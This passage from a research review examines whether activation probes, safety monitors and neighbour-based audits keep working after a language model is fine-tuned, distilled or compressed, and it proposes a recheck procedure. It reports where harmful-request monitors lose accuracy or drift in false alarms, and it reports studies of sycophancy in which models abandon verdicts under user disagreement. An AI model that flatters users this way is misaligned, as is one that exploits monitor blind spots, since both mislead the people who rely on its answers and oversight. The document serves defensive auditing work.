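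Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between internal states and correct answers is an invariant property of the architecture. This goes too far, because a probe could do well across checkpoints by recognising hard questions, since a competition problem is harder than a school exercise at both step 200,000 and step 1,400,000. A classifier given only the question text would test this explanation, but the study's two baselines were the model's loss and a linear probe.

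One of their own experiments adds to the doubt. They damaged the step-800,000 checkpoint of Olmo 3 by adding random noise to its weights. At the higher noise level, the model's average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's predicted score fell only from 52% to 46%. With an AUROC of 0.76, the probe still ranked the questions fairly well, but it badly overestimated how many the model could solve. An auditor could therefore rely on a probe for longer when ranking cases than when estimating a rate or applying a fixed cut-off.

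How long a probe keeps working also depends on its design. The successful probes were small transformers that took in the representations from every layer. A second design used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its existing weights. A LoRA probe from step 200,000 fell from 0.67 to 0.57 by the end of training, probably because its additions were fitted to weights that had since changed. The linear probe averaged only 0.58 even on the checkpoint it was trained on. So the information that lasted was not a simple direction in one layer, and it is hard to say what its persistence implies for distances in that layer.

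### From a base model to its successors

Fine-tuning is a harder test because it changes the model's task. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a "distilled" version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

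The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. The probes' AUROC hardly changed. On XSTest, it started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

A rotation of 30 degrees costs a probe less than one might expect. Let d′ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread,

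AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the classes form round clouds and their direction turns by an angle θ away from the probe, d′ shrinks to d′ cos θ. At 30 degrees, a d′ of 2 becomes 1.73, and the AUROC drops only from 0.92 to 0.89. The probes on the distilled models did better than this, keeping 88 to 98% of the available separation where the formula predicts 82 to 86%. Part of the rotation may therefore have been in directions that the probes ignore. Those same directions count fully towards the distances between cases, so neighbours could have changed more than the probes did.

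Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These directions rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so a large angle is normal for this kind of training and doesn't indicate that a particular concept has changed.

The thresholds were less reliable. A second collection, OR-Bench, includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of these prompts as unsafe in the base models and 38 to 68% in the distilled ones. Someone who kept the old threshold after distillation would block many more harmless requests, even though the probes still ranked prompts about as well. Changing the dataset had an even larger effect. With the model unchanged, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

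Some of the probes' durability may come from the wording of the prompts, which is the same for every model. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the text scored 0.64, and the four base-model probes scored from 0.67 to 0.84. The gap was wider on XSTest, where the text classifier scored 0.73.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. Duan trained linear probes for four properties on two chat models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 43% of the combinations of model, property, layer and update. The figure was 54% when the fine-tuning started from a model compressed to four bits per weight. Compression without fine-tuning caused a loss of that size in only about 2% of combinations.

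The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, but only 8% of those trained on XSTest did. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest too, so the two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

Most of the failures came from the probe, not the representation. Duan trained new probes on updated models, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running prompts through the old and new versions of a model, fitting a map from the new representations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 degraded combinations in the test, where a repair meant regaining half of the loss or getting back above 0.70. The map may have stretched the space as well as rotated it, so the repair shows that the information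 survived but not that the nearest neighbours stayed the same.

### Vectors from the text and from the answer

The two studies also took vectors from different positions in the prompt. Tsatsos used text without chat formatting and averaged the vectors of the last eight tokens. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model's reply begins. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to think this difference matters.

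Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were the work of a human or an AI. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart in every model, but the models' answers mostly didn't reflect this. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34.

To find out where the change happened, Laubrock used activation patching, running one checkpoint while replacing some of its internal vectors with those of another. The experiment compared the base model with the version after supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2 and Apertus, two models with public intermediate stages. From the middle layers upwards, swapping the vectors at the tokens after the text transferred the change in answers from one checkpoint to the other, while swapping the vectors of the text itself did not. In lower layers, the text's own vectors contributed in one of the two models.

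A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra judgments of who had written a text. Adding the judgments shifted the model's answers toward their labels, but probe results at the text's tokens changed little.

If the same is true of neighbours, an audit that averages over a document's own tokens should hold up better after post-training than one that uses the last token before the answer. In a similar small comparison by Duan, probes lost 0.08 AUROC on the model's response and 0.03 on the prompt. But activation patching measures which vectors drive the answer, not whether the same documents remain closest to each other.

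### Distances to fixed anchors

One kind of probe is closer to a neighbour list because it uses distances between examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. The ten smallest angles identify the input's ten nearest anchors by cosine similarity. Rotating the inputs and anchors together leaves all the angles unchanged.

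Bakker and Louizos trained probes on these angles to recognise unsafe XSTest prompts in two Qwen2.5 models. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA on 256 or 512 examples, and tested the old probes. The table gives the range of average drops in AUROC, in hundredths, over four versions of the fine-tuning. "Old anchors" means the anchor vectors still came from the model before fine-tuning.

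| Type of probe | 3-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe, one layer | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Angles in one layer, old anchors | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Angles in one layer, new anchors | 2.6 to 7.6 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Angles over six layers, old anchors | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Angles over six layers, new anchors | 3.2 to 6.5 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

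The six-layer version joins the vectors from six layers into one vector before computing the angles. Its performance dropped little, especially in the larger model, where it lost at most 1.5 points. This result is the main evidence that relative representations keep a monitor usable after an update.

A neighbour-based audit usually resembles the third row. The auditor picks one layer and runs the whole reference set through the new model, so both the case and its possible neighbours have new vectors. The probes in that row lost between 2.6 and 7.6 points, somewhat less than an ordinary probe. Changes in a single layer therefore altered the distances to fixed examples enough to matter. Computing distances over several layers at once might give more durable neighbours, but nobody has tested this with neighbour lists.

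A probe can also fail when it is moved to another model, even if both models hold the relevant information. Bakker and Louizos applied a probe for correct answers to mathematics problems, trained on other models, to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where it scored 52, barely above guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 79. This is an extreme case, because separately trained models differ more than two checkpoints of one run, but it shows that an old probe needs testing on the new model even when the information is still there.

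### Which cases change a model's mind

The strongest evidence against relying on an early audit for later checkpoints concerns behaviour. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied how models give in to users who disagree without offering new evidence. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 models, from early pretraining to release.

Huang and Cai used 240 short accounts of things people had done, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. For each account, they inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as though the model had already given it. The user then either expressed the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The effect of pressure is how much more readily the model abandons the first verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark. Each checkpoint therefore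 has one value per account, and Huang and Cai call this set of values the checkpoint's item map.

They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's map. Some accounts flip easily without any pressure, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's responses without pressure, and then checked how much its map improved on that. With E for the sum of squared errors on accounts held out of the fitting, the score is

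1 − E(responses without pressure and map) / E(responses without pressure)

If the error is 100 without the map and 85 with it, the score is 0.15. The released model's own map scores 1. The table gives the scores for two assistants that share an Olmo 3 base model, using all forms of pressure in the study.

| Earlier checkpoint | Toward Olmo 3 7B Think | Toward Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.04 | 0.09 |
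| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| After preference training | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Post-training produced most of the final pattern. In the three models that Huang and Cai examine most closely, pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15. Across 29 models, the median base-model score was 0.03.

The average amount of yielding was much more stable. The effect of an opposing opinion on the probability of changing the verdict moved by a median of only 0.11, in either direction, between the base model and the release. The effect was already 0.54 in the Olmo 3 base model. An auditor could have correctly reported that this base model often gives in to pressure, but been wrong about which questions make the released assistant give in. A pattern over many cases differs from the nearest precedent to one case in the same way.

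Two assistants built on the same base model can respond very differently to the same account. In the peanut example, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's own assistant. Both are built on Llama 3.1.

Models trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone were an exception. For five such versions of Olmo 3, the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94. Tsatsos's preliminary tests suggest a possible reason. Models from other families that had gone through only reinforcement learning gave almost the same vectors as their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, while distilled models had similarities of 0.79 to 0.96. How much a training stage changes the representations may therefore matter more than which type of training it is.

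Huang and Cai also tested whether an earlier checkpoint can guide an audit with limited time. They used one to pick the fifth of accounts most sensitive to pressure, and compared these with the most sensitive fifth in the released model. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the accounts picked using the checkpoint after preference training were correct, compared with 50% using a different assistant from the same base and 20% expected by chance. The last checkpoint before release is therefore a good guide to which accounts to audit, but a related model is a poor substitute.

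These measurements cover only answers, and a model's neighbours could be more stable than its answers. Huang and Cai checked whether internal representations held more information about the final pattern. For the Olmo 3 models, adding the base model's representations improved the score by 0.07 at 7 billion weights and by 0.17 to 0.18 at 32 billion. Even then, most of the final pattern could not be predicted from the base model.

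### How to recheck an audit

An auditor first has to check that the model they are examining is the intended one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness audit repeated later with identical prompts. Of the four commercial models in the original audit, only one, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. An auditor with access to the weights can compare them directly, which would also catch a loading error like Abrahao's.

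The rest of the recheck could go as follows:

1. Keep the reference set, layer, method of making vectors, measure of distance and k exactly as they were.
2. Measure the noise floor at the audited checkpoint.
3. Build the lists at the new checkpoint and compute the overlap for each case, both at k = 1 and at the k of the original audit.
4. Draw a random sample of cases and judge them again from their new neighbours, without looking at the earlier conclusions.
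5. Test any probe or threshold on labelled cases at the new checkpoint, and reset the threshold if the rate of false alarms has changed.
6. Repeat the whole audit after any new training stage.

The mean overlap over 1,000 cases can be 0.90 even when 100 of them have lost every neighbour. The auditor has no current evidence about those 100, so a list of the cases with the lowest overlap is more useful than the mean. Cases with a small gap between the k-th neighbour and the next one are the most likely to have low overlap, so an auditor can identify many of them in advance.

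Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the conclusions hold, which is why step 4 goes back to the judgments themselves. Let p be the share of all cases whose conclusion has changed. The probability that n randomly chosen cases include no changed conclusion is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of cases had changed, the probability of finding no changes in a recheck of 150 would be about 0.048. An auditor who rechecks 150 cases and finds no changes can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 2%. One change among the 150 would raise this limit to about 3%. To get the limit below 1%, the auditor would need 299 cases without a change.

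A limit of 2% still allows up to 400 changed conclusions in a collection of 20,000 cases. A random sample can also miss rare problems. If training has changed one conclusion in 200, a sample of 150 has a 47% chance of missing all the changes. The auditor should therefore also read the cases with the lowest overlap and those where a mistake would do the most harm, but leave these extra cases out of the calculation, because the formula assumes a random sample.

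A lawyer who reads the same ten precedents twice may also reach different conclusions, and this would look like an effect of training in the recheck. Including some cases with their original neighbour lists gives an estimate of how often reviewers change their conclusions when the list is the same, much as the noise floor does for changes in the lists themselves.

The rule in step 6 is cautious, but the results on fine-tuning justify it. Duan recommends rechecking every probe after any fine-tuning and doing spot checks after compression. When auditing neighbours, it would be sensible to treat a large drop in the learning rate or a new mixture of data as a new stage, even if the developer still calls it pretraining. Within a stage, the random sample and the overlap per case are probably enough, as long as the auditor repeats them on the checkpoint that the developer releases.
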